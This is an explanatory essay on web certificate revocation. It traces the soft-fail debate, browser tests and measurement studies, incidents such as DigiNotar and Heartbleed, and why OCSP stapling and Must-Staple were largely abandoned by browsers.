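So far the browser has asked about the certificate during the attack, but in April 2014 Gibson and Netcraft's Paul Mutton both pointed out that it might already have the answer. Revocation was in the news because of Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software that let attackers steal private keys from servers. CAs revoked more than 80,000 certificates in the week after the bug became public.

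Suppose a CA revokes a bank's stolen certificate on Monday, and on Tuesday a customer's laptop downloads the CA's CRL at home. On Wednesday the customer takes the laptop to the café. The attacker blocks every query, but the laptop already has the list and rejects the certificate.

Gibson made this argument in GRC's *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Chrome's CRLSets*, where he accused Langley of "allowing the perfect to be the enemy of the good". In GRC's *The case for “OCSP Must-Staple”*, however, he accepted the main point about OCSP, that a soft-fail browser treats a revoked certificate as valid if an attacker blocks its access to the responder.

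Mutton explained that a downloaded revocation list protects the laptop only if the CA revoked the certificate before the download and the laptop's copy hasn't expired. A copy could last up to ten days. After that, the attacker can block the download of a new list as easily as an OCSP query. But the attacker can't tell which victims already have the list, and some of them would see a warning, so the attacker couldn't rely on the certificate working.

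Langley replied within days in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014). He didn't deny that a stored list would help, but argued that browsers hardly ever had one because they preferred OCSP to downloading lists.

He knew of one exception, which he called very obscure. Windows' built-in certificate software, which Internet Explorer and Chrome both used, downloaded a CA's revocation list once it had stored 50 or more OCSP responses for that CA. CAs knew about this and split their lists into parts to save bandwidth, so the part a laptop downloaded probably didn't include the old certificate of the site under attack.

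Mutton's figures mostly support Langley. A little over 4% of valid certificates, including the one for Skype's login page, could be revoked only through a CRL. A browser that checked CRLs might well have a stored copy of the list for these certificates. Mutton agreed that for most other sites, the browser wouldn't download a list and the attacker could block the OCSP query. Firefox had just removed the last of its CRL checking, so its users didn't have the protection of a stored CRL.

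Stored answers can also cause a browser to accept a revoked certificate. Netcraft described a case in which a CA had revoked a certificate in the chain for McAfee's online store. Browsers could keep the relevant CRL for up to six months, so a regular customer's browser with an old copy might keep accepting the certificate long after a new visitor's browser had started to block it.

Langley was right about the browsers of 2014, but Gibson made the better general point that an attacker can't block an answer that has already arrived. Langley partly agreed, writing that Gibson's argument was really for downloading revocations in advance, as Chrome's CRLSet did, and that soft-fail checks were an absurdly roundabout way to do that.

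*F-PKI* (2021), a proposal for changing how browsers decide which certificates to trust, uses the same idea. It recommends that soft-fail browsers keep each certificate they receive until it expires, so that they still have the rules it contains if an attacker later blocks the connection.

Dickinson, Smith and Seamons (2019), in *Leveraging Locality of Reference for Certificate Revocation*, proposed that an organisation keep a table of the certificates its members have recently encountered, regularly recheck each certificate's revocation status and send the results to members' computers. In a simulation with 60 days of traffic from Brigham Young University, a table that kept certificates for 45 days after their last use already had the status for 99.86% of connections.

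This is much better than a stray CRL on a Windows laptop, but the figure again covers only ordinary connections, and an attacker can pick a site that few people at the university visit. Once a bank has replaced a stolen certificate, nobody at the university will encounter the old one in normal use, so it would presumably drop out of the table after 45 days, and a thief could wait until then. The table does stop the easiest attack, in which the attacker only has to block one query at the right moment.

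### Attacks that need no control of the network

Langley's argument assumes that an attacker has to intercept traffic, but he recognised that this isn't true for every use of certificates. In code signing, software companies sign their programs so that a computer can check who made them. Criminals who steal a company's signing key can sign a malicious program and email it to a victim anywhere, without intercepting any traffic.

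Suppose the CA has revoked the company's certificate and the victim opens the attachment at home. The victim's computer checks the certificate with the CA, receives the answer "revoked" and rejects the signature. The criminals can email the victim but don't control the victim's network, so they can't block the answer. In the 2014 post, Langley wrote that soft-fail is valuable here because it raises the attacker's costs substantially. The check that slowed down Apple's customers in 2020 was of this kind, so Apple had a better reason to use soft-fail there than browser makers had on the web.

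*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) studied how well revocation works for signed Windows programs. Under the code-signing rules, which are stricter than soft-fail, a computer should treat a program as unsigned if it can't check the certificate. The paper warned that if a computer used soft-fail instead, malicious programs would still count as validly signed whenever the revocation data was unavailable.

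They found that this could happen without anyone blocking a query. Of 145,582 code-signing certificates, 788 contained no address for a CRL or a responder. They also had trouble reaching 13 of the 215 CRLs and 15 of the 131 responders they identified from the certificates.

An attacker with several stolen certificates can choose one whose revocation check is likely to go unanswered, rather than wait for a random failure. A certificate with no responder address, or one from a CA whose responder is often down, gets past a soft-fail check without any interference. Mutton noticed that an attacker on the web could similarly look for certificates that neither a CRL nor Chrome's list covered. A check can therefore be less likely than average to get an answer during an attack, even when the attacker can't control the network.

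Like an attacker near a web server, criminals can replace a revoked signing certificate, although they have to pay for the new one. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that found ordinary code-signing certificates selling on underground markets for $350 to $1,000, and the more trusted extended validation kind for $1,600 to $3,000. Langley's claim that the attacker would need to intercept OCSP checks is too strong, because buying another certificate may be cheaper.

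CAs were also slow to revoke certificates, taking an average of 171 days after the malicious programs first appeared, according to Kim and colleagues. Before revocation, a check would have returned "good", so soft-fail and hard-fail would both have let the program through.

Mutton suggested two uses for soft-fail on the web that also involve no interception. In one, a fraudster registers a misleading name such as paypol.com, gets a genuine certificate for it and sends victims a link. If the CA revokes the certificate, soft-fail works because the fraudster can't block the victims' queries. But the fraudster controls the domain and could staple an old "good" answer for a few days or apply to another CA, so the check would be little more than a nuisance.

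His other example was a domain that changes hands while the former owner still holds a valid certificate for it. This is less convincing, because visitors now reach the new owner's server. The former owner would have to intercept their traffic to use the old certificate, so Langley's argument would apply again.

### When soft-fail raises the attacker's costs

"Completely useless", Langley's verdict in 2014, was therefore too sweeping for certificates in general, although it came close to the truth for web browsers. A soft-fail check is worthless against a particular attacker if the client has no stored "revoked" answer and any one of these conditions holds:

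- The attacker can block the query or the reply with the same access that the attack already requires.
- The attacker has an old "good" answer that is still valid, and the client will accept it.
- The attacker can replace the revoked certificate with a new one at little cost.
- The client can't get an answer anyway, because the certificate has no responder address or the responder is down.

If none of these conditions holds, the client receives the "revoked" answer and the attack fails. To continue, an attacker has to bring about one of them, so soft-fail raises the cost of an attack by the cost of the cheapest condition. That might be a few hundred dollars for criminals who email signed malware and need another certificate, but it is nothing for the attacker in the café.

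## What did tests and real incidents show?

It was easy to test whether browsers accepted certificates they could not check, by breaking the check and seeing what the browser displayed. Langley did this in March 2011 and described the results on ImperialViolet. He wrote a simple proxy, a program that passes traffic between a browser and the internet. It let HTTPS connections through but answered every other request, including all revocation checks, with a general error message. He then visited a site with an extended validation certificate.

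| Browser | What the user saw |
|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 8 on Windows | The page, with the green bar still in place |
| Firefox 3.6 on Windows | The page, without the green bar |
| Chrome 12 on Windows, and Chrome on a Mac | The page, with a warning icon |
| Safari, Firefox 4 on a Mac, Firefox 3.6 and Chrome on Linux | The page, with no warning |

Langley chose a site he hadn't visited before to rule out stored answers, and he watched the network to confirm that Internet Explorer's checks were going through the proxy. He still didn't notice that Firefox's green bar had disappeared until a reader pointed it out. If a browser security engineer looking for a warning missed this one, few ordinary users would have noticed it. Chrome showed the same icon it used for pages that load some content without encryption, and Langley suspected that many people would ignore it.

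He found one case of hard-fail. When the revocation check failed, Chrome on Windows and Macs refused to open sites that tell browsers to connect only over HTTPS. Langley later changed that behaviour.

### Comodo and DigiNotar

Langley wrote that "an event this week" had made him wonder how well revocation worked. This was almost certainly the break-in at Comodo, a large CA, where an intruder had just obtained fraudulent certificates for several well-known sites. One was for addons.mozilla.org, where Firefox users download extensions.

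Comodo revoked the certificates, but Mutton recounts that Mozilla still released new versions of Firefox that blocked some of them by name. Mozilla would not have needed to do this if it had trusted its own online check to stop a revoked certificate.

Later that year an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a smaller Dutch CA, and issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates. Someone used one of them, issued for google.com, to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the break-in, found that DigiNotar's responder had received queries about this certificate from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran.

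So the victims' browsers did check whether the certificate had been revoked, and the attacker didn't block those checks. But DigiNotar didn't revoke the certificate until the end of August, after weeks of use, so even a hard-fail browser would have accepted it until then. DigiNotar also had no complete record of the certificates the intruder had issued, so it couldn't revoke them all. Browser makers responded with software updates that removed DigiNotar from the list of trusted CAs.

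That remedy works only for a CA that few sites depend on. According to *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016), one key belonging to the CA GoDaddy had signed 26% of all valid certificates in March 2013. Removing that key from browsers would have cut users off from about a quarter of certified sites. Comodo also had many customers, and browser makers blocked the individual certificates instead of the whole company.

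### Heartbleed

In April 2014 the Heartbleed bug meant that a large part of the web needed to revoke certificates at the same time. According to Liu and colleagues, CAs had revoked a little over 1% of unexpired certificates before Heartbleed and over 8% by March 2015, mostly because of the bug. Earlier research they cite found that a month after the announcement, only about 13% of the site owners who needed to revoke a certificate had done so.

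The consulting firm Accenture had run one of its sites on the vulnerable software. It replaced the site's certificate on 14 April and had the old one revoked, but the old certificate gave the address of a certificate revocation list (CRL) and not of an OCSP responder.

Mutton worked out what would happen if a thief had the old key:

- Internet Explorer checked the CRL and would have blocked the thief, provided it could get the list.
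- Chrome would have blocked the thief too, because Google had included this certificate in the list it sends to browsers.
- Firefox 28 didn't check CRLs, so it would have opened the thief's page without the green bar.
- Safari didn't check CRLs for extended validation certificates either, and would have kept the green bar.

Firefox and Safari users would have stayed exposed until the certificate expired in November, even with nobody interfering with their connections to the CA.

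Mutton also described a bug in Chrome on Linux. When the browser checked an extended validation certificate and received the response "revoked", it opened the page anyway and only removed the green bar. Netcraft had reported the bug to Google in August 2013. Google rated it low severity and hadn't fixed it eight months later.

### Thirty browsers and 244 certificates

Langley had tried one site and one kind of failure. Liu and colleagues tested browsers much more systematically and also surveyed the certificates that websites were using.

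The survey extracted about 5 million valid website certificates from 74 scans of the whole IPv4 internet, made between October 2013 and March 2015. It downloaded 2,800 CRLs every day for six months to see which of these certificates the CAs had revoked. The 8% figure comes from this survey and includes certificates that sites had already stopped using. Among certificates still in use, only about 0.6% had been revoked, though the sites using them included ones run by Apple, Adobe and the US government.

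For the browser tests, the researchers made their own CA and installed it in each browser, so that they could create any certificate they liked. They prepared 244 configurations, each on its own web server. The configurations differed in these ways:

- whether the certificate was an extended validation one
- whether the browser could check it by CRL, OCSP or both
- how many intermediate certificates, in which one CA vouches for another, linked it to the trusted CA
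- which certificate in this chain the CA had revoked
- whether the check got an answer, and if not, why

A script on a test page then tried to load a file from every server. If the file loaded, the browser had accepted the certificate. Liu and colleagues ran this test on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. By default, none of them both made all the checks and rejected certificates whose status it couldn't get.

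When the status of the website's own certificate was unavailable, Internet Explorer 7 to 9 and all the other browsers tested accepted the certificate. Internet Explorer 10 asked the user whether to continue, and version 11 rejected the certificate. So Microsoft had shipped a hard-fail browser, at least for this case, while other companies were arguing that it couldn't be done.

Safari and the newer version of Opera were stricter about one intermediate certificate in the chain and rejected some chains if they couldn't get its status. This was probably tolerable because huge numbers of sites share a few intermediate certificates, so a browser can often reuse a status it already has.

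Chrome, by contrast, made no revocation check for ordinary certificates on a Mac. On Windows, it checked only an intermediate certificate, and only if that certificate listed a CRL and no OCSP responder.

None of the phone browsers the researchers tested checked any certificate for revocation, so the question of how to treat a missing answer didn't arise. They tested Safari on iPhones, Chrome and the built-in browser on Android, and Internet Explorer on Windows Phone, mostly in simulators that ran the full operating system. They left out Firefox for Android because they couldn't add their CA to it. The researchers thought the developers had left out the checks deliberately to save users' bandwidth.

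### Measurements on real users

Laboratory tests show what a browser does with its default settings, but not how many people use each browser. Geoff Huston of APNIC took up that question in March 2022, after the CA Thawte revoked some Russian banks' certificates, prompting speculation that this was a sanction. He wanted to know whether the revocations would have any effect.

Huston and Damas (2022) describe in *Revocation*, a conference talk, how they tested whether browsers accept a revoked certificate. They got a certificate from Let's Encrypt, revoked it immediately and put it on a web server. They then ran an online advertisement with a script that made each viewer's browser connect to that server. The server recorded every connection attempt and whether the browser then fetched the page, which it would do only if it had accepted the revoked certificate.

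*What's going on with certificate revocation?* (APNIC, 2022) reports 16,480,316 attempts over five days to load a page whose certificate had been revoked. The browser fetched the page in 79% of them. APNIC's Geoff Huston had expected roughly this result because his own trials suggested that only Firefox and browsers on Apple devices checked for revocation, and together these had about 20% of the market.

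About four in five browsers accepted a certificate that its CA had revoked. This was the easiest case for an online check, since the responder was working and no attacker was on the path to block OCSP queries. The other 21% may overstate how many browsers checked, because a connection can break off for other reasons.

In *Revocation Speedrun* (2023), Frieß, Schulmann and Waidner followed a fraudulent certificate from its discovery to the user's browser, measuring once in 2022 and again in 2023. Since 2018, Google and Apple have required CAs to enter new certificates in public logs, and site owners who watch these logs can spot certificates their company didn't request. With the help of these logs, discovery and revocation together took 6.5 hours on average.

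*Revocation Speedrun* reports that about 83% of observed clients ignored revocation status completely, and that every browser studied was soft-fail. Of the clients that did check, a stapled answer could still trick 35% into accepting a revoked certificate. These figures imply that about 11% of all observed clients would have rejected a revoked certificate from an attacker who used stapling but didn't block anything.

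The figures of 79% and 83% come from separate teams and are close enough to support each other, although the mix of browsers may have differed.

### Laboratory tests after 2020

Berbecaru and Lioy (2023), in *An Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Revocation and Related Privacy Issues*, ran similar laboratory tests on six desktop browsers on Windows, Linux and macOS. When neither the responder nor the CRL was available, Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Internet Explorer accepted the certificate without a warning.

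This contradicts the 2015 result for Internet Explorer. Microsoft may have relaxed the rule, or the two teams may have set up their tests differently. Either way, the one mainstream example of hard-fail for website certificates had disappeared or was weaker than it had seemed.

An accidental incompatibility in the test set-up also made Chrome and Opera soft-fail on macOS, with no attacker involved. A browser can send an OCSP query in two formats, and the researchers' responder supported only one of them. On Windows, both browsers received an error message and tried again in the other format. On macOS they didn't try again, so they accepted revoked extended validation certificates.

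*Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022) reports that when a revocation check failed on an extended validation certificate, Edge treated the certificate as an ordinary one. Users were very unlikely to notice, because browser makers had by then moved the extra information about extended validation certificates deep into the menus.

Huston covered the subject again in an April 2026 APNIC article, which lists Safari and Firefox as browsers that make OCSP checks and Chrome as one that doesn't. *CRLSets*, part of Google's Chromium documentation, likewise states that Chrome doesn't generally make online checks, though a company can turn on OCSP for its employees.

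His results for stapled answers are harder to interpret, because a table in the article gives "No" for Chrome while the text says Chrome supports only stapled OCSP. Differences between operating systems probably explain part of this conflict. In 2022 Huston and Damas had found that Chrome rejected a certificate with a stapled "revoked" answer on Macs and iPhones, but accepted it on Windows, Android and Linux. A browser can also request a stapled answer and then ignore it, as Android browsers did in 2015, so "supports stapling" may mean that a browser uses the answer or only that it requests one. There is no such conflict for Firefox, which Mozilla documents as using a valid stapled answer and then making no other check.

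In his last and simplest test, Huston got a certificate from Let's Encrypt for a test address on 21 April 2026. He revoked it the same day and confirmed that its serial number was on the CA's CRL. After waiting 48 hours, he opened the site in Firefox 148, Chrome 147 and Safari, and all three accepted the certificate.

Let's Encrypt had stopped supporting OCSP and the certificate contained no responder address, so this did not test soft-fail. The browsers had no responder to query and depended on revocation data their makers had already sent them. Huston also used only one certificate, for a site he had set up himself, which can't show how often those data are missing. But the owner of a small site who revoked a certificate that week could not have assumed that browsers would detect the revocation two days later.

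### The record of actual attacks

All these tests show that a thief could have used a revoked certificate, but there is very little evidence that anyone did so on the web. In the DigiNotar attack, the best-documented one with a fraudulent certificate, the damage came before revocation. Mutton's account of Accenture describes what a thief could have done, and he noted that most servers' logs were unlikely to show whether anyone had used Heartbleed to steal a key.

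Some servers keep using certificates after they have been revoked. In *Trust Issue(r)s*, Cerenius, Kaller and colleagues combined internet scans with revocation data for certificates that expired in March 2020. They found 7% of the revoked certificates still in use, and estimated the true share at 24% or more because infrequent scans would miss some. The rate was highest for certificates where the CA gave a stolen or exposed key as the reason for revocation.

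That is worrying, but it mostly reflects owners who hadn't replaced their certificates. A scan of public servers wouldn't find a fake access point in a café, so the study can't show how often thieves used these keys.

The number of revocations doesn't help much either, because most have nothing to do with attacks. Huston and Damas looked at a revocation list from the CA Entrust with 5,072 entries. In 3,236 cases the owner had replaced the certificate, and in 387 the key had been compromised. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) reports that Let's Encrypt revoked 1.7 million certificates in March 2020 because of a bug in how it had checked whether it was allowed to issue them. Cerenius and colleagues note that this bug didn't affect users' security.

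Investigators who start late may find that the revocation data is gone. CAs only have to keep a certificate's status available until the certificate expires, and they generally remove it within a week after that. A blocked OCSP query may also leave no clear trace on the victim's side.

Attacks of this kind were probably rare, but the lack of known cases is weak evidence for that, because a successful attack would be very hard to detect.

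### The stalemate between site owners and browser makers

Liu and colleagues described a stalemate in which certificate owners rarely revoked and browsers rarely checked for revocation, each because of the other. The measurements don't fully support either half of that explanation.

Heartbleed was close to a natural experiment on browser makers. Within a year, the share of unexpired certificates that CAs had revoked rose from about 1% to over 8%. If the rarity of revocations had been the main obstacle to checking, browser makers should have become more interested in it. Instead, Langley wrote on ImperialViolet later in April 2014 that revocation still didn't work, and the phone browsers that Liu and colleagues tested the following year made no checks.

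Langley's main objection was that an attacker can block the check. That objection would hold even if revoked certificates were still rare on the sites people visited, as a browser maker could argue.

Liu and colleagues reported site owners' argument but didn't survey the owners. There were other reasons not to revoke. StartCom, for example, gave certificates away but charged $24.90 to revoke one. In the data from Cerenius and colleagues, the share of certificates revoked ranged from 0.01% at the CA cPanel to 17% at GoDaddy. Browsers were the same for both companies' customers, so the difference must come from something else, such as the CAs' rules and procedures.

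The stalemate would not have ended if only owners had changed their habits. By 2023, an owner who watched the public logs could get a fraudulent certificate revoked within hours, but about five in six browsers would still have accepted it.

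## Why did stapling and Must-Staple not solve the problem?

When a browser asks a CA whether a certificate has been revoked, it sends the query over a network that an attacker may control. With stapling, the website fetches the signed OCSP response for its own certificate and sends it to visitors along with the certificate, so the browser doesn't need to contact the CA.

The exchange between browser and server comes from Eastlake (2011), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Extensions*. For bank.example, stapling works like this:

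1. The bank's server asks the CA's responder about the bank's certificate and stores the signed answer.
2. A customer's browser opens a connection, and its first message includes a request for the certificate's status.
3. The server sends its certificate and, straight after it, the stored answer.
4. The browser checks the answer's signature, dates and status, and breaks off the connection if anything is wrong.
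5. The server fetches a new answer before the old one expires.

The browser doesn't have to trust the server about whether its certificate has been revoked, because only the CA can sign a "good" answer. Eastlake said little about how a server should fetch and store the CA's answers, and that omission caused much of the later trouble.

Stapling deals with most complaints about online checks. The customer doesn't wait for a second connection, and Sullivan reported that reliable stapling made connections up to 30% faster. The CA sees queries from the bank's server but not from the bank's customers. A hotel's login page can staple its own answer, so guests can open the page before they have access to the responder. Most answers are valid for days, so a server that already has one can keep sending it while the responder is down.

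### Leaving out the staple

Eastlake's specification allowed a server to send no answer even when the browser requested one, and most servers sent none. GRC cited a Netcraft survey from July 2013 in which only 22% of certificates came with a stapled answer. More than 95% of those came from Microsoft's server software, which stapled by default. Five years later, Chung, Lok and colleagues found stapling at roughly 35% of popular sites whose certificates supported OCSP (*Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*). A browser that rejected every certificate without a staple would have blocked most of the web.

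The attacker in the café, who has the bank's stolen key and its revoked certificate, doesn't staple anything. The browser treats the server as one that doesn't support stapling. It either skips the check or queries the CA itself, and the attacker blocks the query as before. Eastlake had warned that an attacker with a stolen key "probably would" pretend not to support the feature. He advised that browsers requiring an answer either contact the responder directly or give up on the connection, which were the same two options they had before stapling.

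The browser doesn't know whether the legitimate server would have sent an answer, so it can't conclude anything from a missing one (Hallam-Baker, 2015, *X.509v3 Transport Layer Security (TLS) Feature Extension*).

### A certificate that requires an answer

Hallam-Baker, who worked at Comodo, proposed recording in the certificate that the server will always staple an answer. The CA can add this mark, called Must-Staple, when a site owner requests a certificate. A browser that recognises the mark should reject the certificate if no valid answer comes with it, unless the browser can get the answer elsewhere.

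The mark is part of what the CA signs, so a thief can't remove it without breaking the signature. In the café, the attacker with a marked certificate now has three options:

- Staple nothing, in which case the browser rejects the certificate.
- Staple the CA's current answer, which is "revoked", with the same result.
- Staple a "good" answer from before the revocation, which works until that answer expires.

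With Must-Staple, an attacker gains nothing by blocking the browser's traffic to the CA, because the attacker has to send proof that the certificate has not been revoked over the same connection as the certificate itself. Must-Staple is still hard-fail, but only for sites that have asked for it and whose servers can fetch that proof in advance. It avoids most of the accidents that made hard-fail impractical, such as captive portals and slow responders, because they happen between the browser and the CA, and the browser no longer contacts the CA.

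The mark protects only against theft of a marked certificate. Someone who tricks a CA into issuing a new certificate for bank.example would be unlikely to ask for the mark, as Hallam-Baker acknowledged. Alternatively, the website could announce in its replies that it always staples, and browsers could remember this. *Requiring OCSP Stapling as a directive in HSTS*, a mailing-list proposal, targeted fraudulently issued certificates, because the browser would expect a staple whichever certificate the site presented. But a browser that had never visited the real site would not know to expect one. The PKI Consortium (2014), an industry group of CAs, listed this "first visit" problem as the drawback of the announcement, and the need for a new certificate as the drawback of the mark.

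### The days after revocation

Suppose a CA signs a new answer for the bank's certificate every three days, and each answer is valid for seven. If it signs one on 1 June and revokes the certificate on 3 June, a thief who saved that answer can keep stapling it until 8 June, five days after the revocation. With this schedule, the gap is always between four and seven days. After that, the thief has no valid "good" answer and can't get a new one.

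Without Must-Staple, a thief who had stolen a certificate's private key could have blocked revocation checks until the certificate expired, which in 2014 could take up to five years. Must-Staple would have cut that exposure to days.

Writing for Mozilla, Smith (2013), in *Changes to improve OCSP interoperability, security, and usability*, proposed lowering the maximum lifetime of an OCSP answer from ten days to 48 hours, because an attacker can choose which unexpired answer to staple. But a shorter lifetime also reduces how long a website can operate without its CA. A server with a stored seven-day answer can keep working through a CA outage of several days, while a one-hour answer gives it hardly any protection. Sullivan found a CA whose answers lasted an hour and which published each new one at the moment the old one expired, so a server couldn't always have a valid answer however often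 it asked. The CA fixed this by publishing every half hour.

A 48-hour validity period looks like a reasonable compromise, since most outages lasted only hours, but some CAs far exceeded it. Chung and colleagues found 11 responders whose answers were valid for more than a month, in one case for 1,251 days, and another 45 that gave no expiry date. Unless the browser set its own limit, a thief could have replayed one of those answers for as long as the certificate lasted.

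### Support from both sides

GRC, whose founder Gibson had attacked Langley over Chrome's revocation list, called Must-Staple "the best imperfect system possible". It argued that a better system would require the CA to sign a fresh answer for every connection on the internet, which nobody knew how to do.

Langley also supported Must-Staple, though less enthusiastically. In an ImperialViolet post of April 2014, he wrote that a scalable solution would probably be short-lived certificates or "something like OCSP Must Staple". He regarded the two as nearly equivalent, because a certificate that lasts for years but needs a new OCSP response every few days behaves like one that lasts a few days, although it is less efficient.

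Tiemann was more doubtful. In October 2012, on a mailing list for CAs and browser makers, he predicted that people would avoid the Must-Staple mark because it would give them a certificate "with an increased chance of spectacular failure" from causes partly outside their control. "What do they stand to gain?" he asked. Langley (2012), in *Must Staple Draft*, replied that hard-fail entailed this risk. A couple of CAs had said they had interested customers, and he was happy to support them.

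### Was the web ready in 2018?

Tiemann's prediction held up. In April 2018, two and a half years after the standard came out, Chung and colleagues examined 112.8 million valid certificates. They found Must-Staple in 29,709 of them, or 0.02%, and Let's Encrypt had issued 97% of those. Only 100 certificates from the million most popular sites had it.

To find out why, they tested the CAs, the browsers and the web servers separately.

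"Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?" tested the CAs' side by querying 536 responders about 14,634 certificates every hour from 25 April to 4 September 2018. The queries were sent from Oregon, Virginia, São Paulo, Paris, Sydney and Seoul. At least one outage was seen from at least one of these places for 36.8% of responders, and most outages lasted a few hours. Comodo's responders were unreachable from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul for two hours on 25 April, which affected about 163,000 of the million most popular sites. Nine DigiCert responders were unreachable from Seoul for five hours in August, which affected 77,000 of those sites.

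The 36.8% figure overstates the problem because it counts a responder that failed for an hour in one city the same as one that failed everywhere for a week. Chung and colleagues concluded that outages were no barrier to Must-Staple, because the median answer was valid for a week and a server could rely on a stored one during an outage. Stapling also makes regional failures matter less. For much of the study, nobody in São Paulo could check a certificate belonging to the bank Wells Fargo, because the responder returned an error there. A Wells Fargo server in the United States could have fetched the answer and stapled it for customers in Brazil.

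A few CAs had faults that a stored answer can't fix. Eight responders consistently sent replies that no browser could read, including empty ones, the single character "0" and pages of JavaScript. Five others gave the status "good" for at least one certificate on the CA's own CRL. Two of these CAs explained that they kept separate databases for OCSP and CRLs.

To test browsers, the researchers got a certificate marked Must-Staple from Let's Encrypt, put it on a server with stapling turned off, and opened the site in 16 combinations of browser and operating system. All of them requested a stapled answer, but only Firefox on Windows, macOS, Linux and Android refused the certificate when none came. Chrome, Safari, Opera, Edge and Internet Explorer accepted it. So did Firefox on the iPhone, probably because Apple required browsers there to use its own software for loading pages. None of the browsers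 that accepted the certificate queried the CA instead, so a thief wouldn't have had to block that query.

### Apache and Nginx

Chung and colleagues also tested the two most popular web server programs, Apache and Nginx, with a responder the researchers controlled.

| Does the server... | Apache 2.4.18 | Nginx 1.13.12 |
|---|---|---|
| fetch an answer before the first visitor arrives? | No, the first visitor has to wait | No, the first visitor gets no staple |
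| store the answer for later visitors? | Yes | Yes |
| stop sending an answer that has expired? | No | Yes |
| keep a valid answer when the responder fails? | No | Yes |

If a site used Nginx with a Must-Staple certificate, the first Firefox user to arrive would see an error page. Tiemann (2012) had quoted the same limitation from Nginx's own notes six years earlier, in *Must Staple Draft*.

Apache's last fault was worse because it removed the main advantage of stapling. A server should be able to keep using a stored OCSP response while the responder is down, but Apache discarded the response as soon as the outage began.

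On 19 May 2017, Let's Encrypt's OCSP responders went offline for a while. Hanno Böck's *The Problem with OCSP Stapling and Must Staple* (2017) reports that when his Apache servers tried to renew an answer and the responder returned an error, they replaced the valid answer with the error and stapled that. Firefox then showed users an error page. Someone had reported the fault in 2014.

Böck had already switched off the setting that made Apache pass on the responder's errors, but his visitors still complained. The responder was unreachable that morning, and in that case Apache generated its own "tryLater" reply and stapled it. A second setting controlled this behaviour, but Apache's documentation wrongly said it had no effect once the first was off. Even with both set correctly, Apache would stop stapling during an outage instead of using the answer it already had. Böck concluded that Must-Staple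 with either program was "a reliable way to shoot yourself in the foot".

An outage blocked visitors to sites whose owners had turned on stapling to protect them, whereas soft-fail browsers would have ignored the outage. One of Böck's readers gave up on Nginx's version of stapling because it took about six settings to get right and was hard to test.

These problems were avoidable. Cloudflare rewrote its system to fetch OCSP responses centrally, renew them well before they expired and never store an invalid one. Sullivan reported that it then stapled a response on over 99.9% of connections. Cloudflare put a Must-Staple certificate on its own blog, but advised customers against using them for the time being, because a newly installed certificate could go without a response for several seconds. Apache eventually got a much better implementation, which Böck recommended in 2020, almost five years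 after the Must-Staple standard was published.

### Why Chrome declined

In March 2016 a user asked Chrome's developers what was keeping them from supporting Must-Staple. Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team replied in the thread, *Feature request* (2016), that the state of OCSP software was "bad. Real bad." He said a site would send some visitors unusable stapled responses unless it ran Microsoft's server or had written its own code. Many computers also had their clocks set wrong, so they would reject valid responses. Affected users would see error pages for safe sites and learn to distrust the warnings.

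The user objected that this was the site owner's decision, and argued that an owner who had monitored the server's answers and was satisfied with them should be free to use Must-Staple and have the browser honour it. Sleevi replied that owners had no good way of knowing what their visitors saw.

The objection is fair for faults on the server, which an owner can test from outside, but not for faults on the visitor's side. The 2018 measurements support Sleevi on clocks, since 17% of responders sent answers that became valid at the second of the request, and another 3% sent answers that weren't valid yet. If the server had stapled these answers straight away, a visitor whose clock was a minute slow could have rejected them.

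The user also pointed out that Mozilla had gone ahead. Sleevi answered that Mozilla "simply didn't measure it". Emily Stark, also of the Chrome team, added that Chrome could learn from how the feature worked out in Firefox.

Chrome tried to supply the missing feedback with a scheme called Expect-Staple, which let a site ask Chrome to report connections that arrived without a valid staple while still opening the page. Helme drafted a version of it in *Designing a new security header* and saw it as a way for site owners to find out whether they were ready for Must-Staple. Some of the reports were useless. In *Turn off Expect-Staple reporting for private roots*, estark explained that many came from networks where a proxy intercepts traffic and presents its own certificate, which has no staple. Chrome never moved from reporting to enforcement, and by 2019 its developers had closed the request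 for Must-Staple as "Won't Fix".

### What happened to Firefox

Mozilla had trouble with strict stapling even before the Must-Staple mark existed. Smith wrote in 2013 that Mozilla had built strict stapling into Firefox 25 to prepare for Must-Staple, but had to turn it off just before the release because too many sites failed. Mozilla's *Improving Revocation* (2015) announced that Firefox 45 would enforce the mark with an error page that users couldn't dismiss.

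In 2017, Microsoft's cloud servers sent faulty stapled OCSP responses. In the bug report *re-think strictness of OCSP stapling given that other browsers aren't as strict*, Mozilla's developers at first leaned towards staying strict. They reasoned that Microsoft might never have noticed its mistake if Firefox had let the pages load. Soft-fail had always suppressed this kind of feedback.

But on 15 October 2017, Firefox blocked a seemingly random set of sites for about 24 hours, although their certificates were valid and other browsers opened them. The site owners couldn't fix the problem, and ordinary users could reach the sites only by switching browsers. The following month, Mozilla merged a change titled "give up on ocsp stapling strictness because we can't have nice things". From Firefox 58 on, the browser treated the most common kinds of faulty staple as if they had expired.

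That change concerned faulty staples in general. Firefox 60 still refused marked certificates that came with no staple, which led to more complaints. In May 2019 Laíns, in *[firefox] MOZILLA_PKIX_ERROR_REQUIRED_TLS_FEATURE_MISSING*, reported that Firefox wouldn't open Stack Overflow, a popular site for programmers. According to a Mozilla bug report, a smaller site was broken only in Firefox; it had bought a marked certificate, but its hosting company couldn't turn on stapling. Sylvestre, in *MOZILLA_PKIX_ERROR_REQUIRED_TLS_FEATURE_MISSING*, asked for a way past the error page, because Chromium opened the article that Firefox had blocked.

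In another Mozilla bug report, a hosting company complained that it could not turn on stapling because Firefox rejected stapled "tryLater" replies. A developer in the same discussion said it was "bananas" that Apache sent them. Both criticisms had merit, but neither party could fix the software it was criticizing.

### Going first

Must-Staple needed CAs to run reliable OCSP responders, server software to keep valid OCSP responses ready to staple, site owners to request certificates with the Must-Staple extension, and browsers to enforce it. Any party that acted before the others had to deal with the resulting failures.

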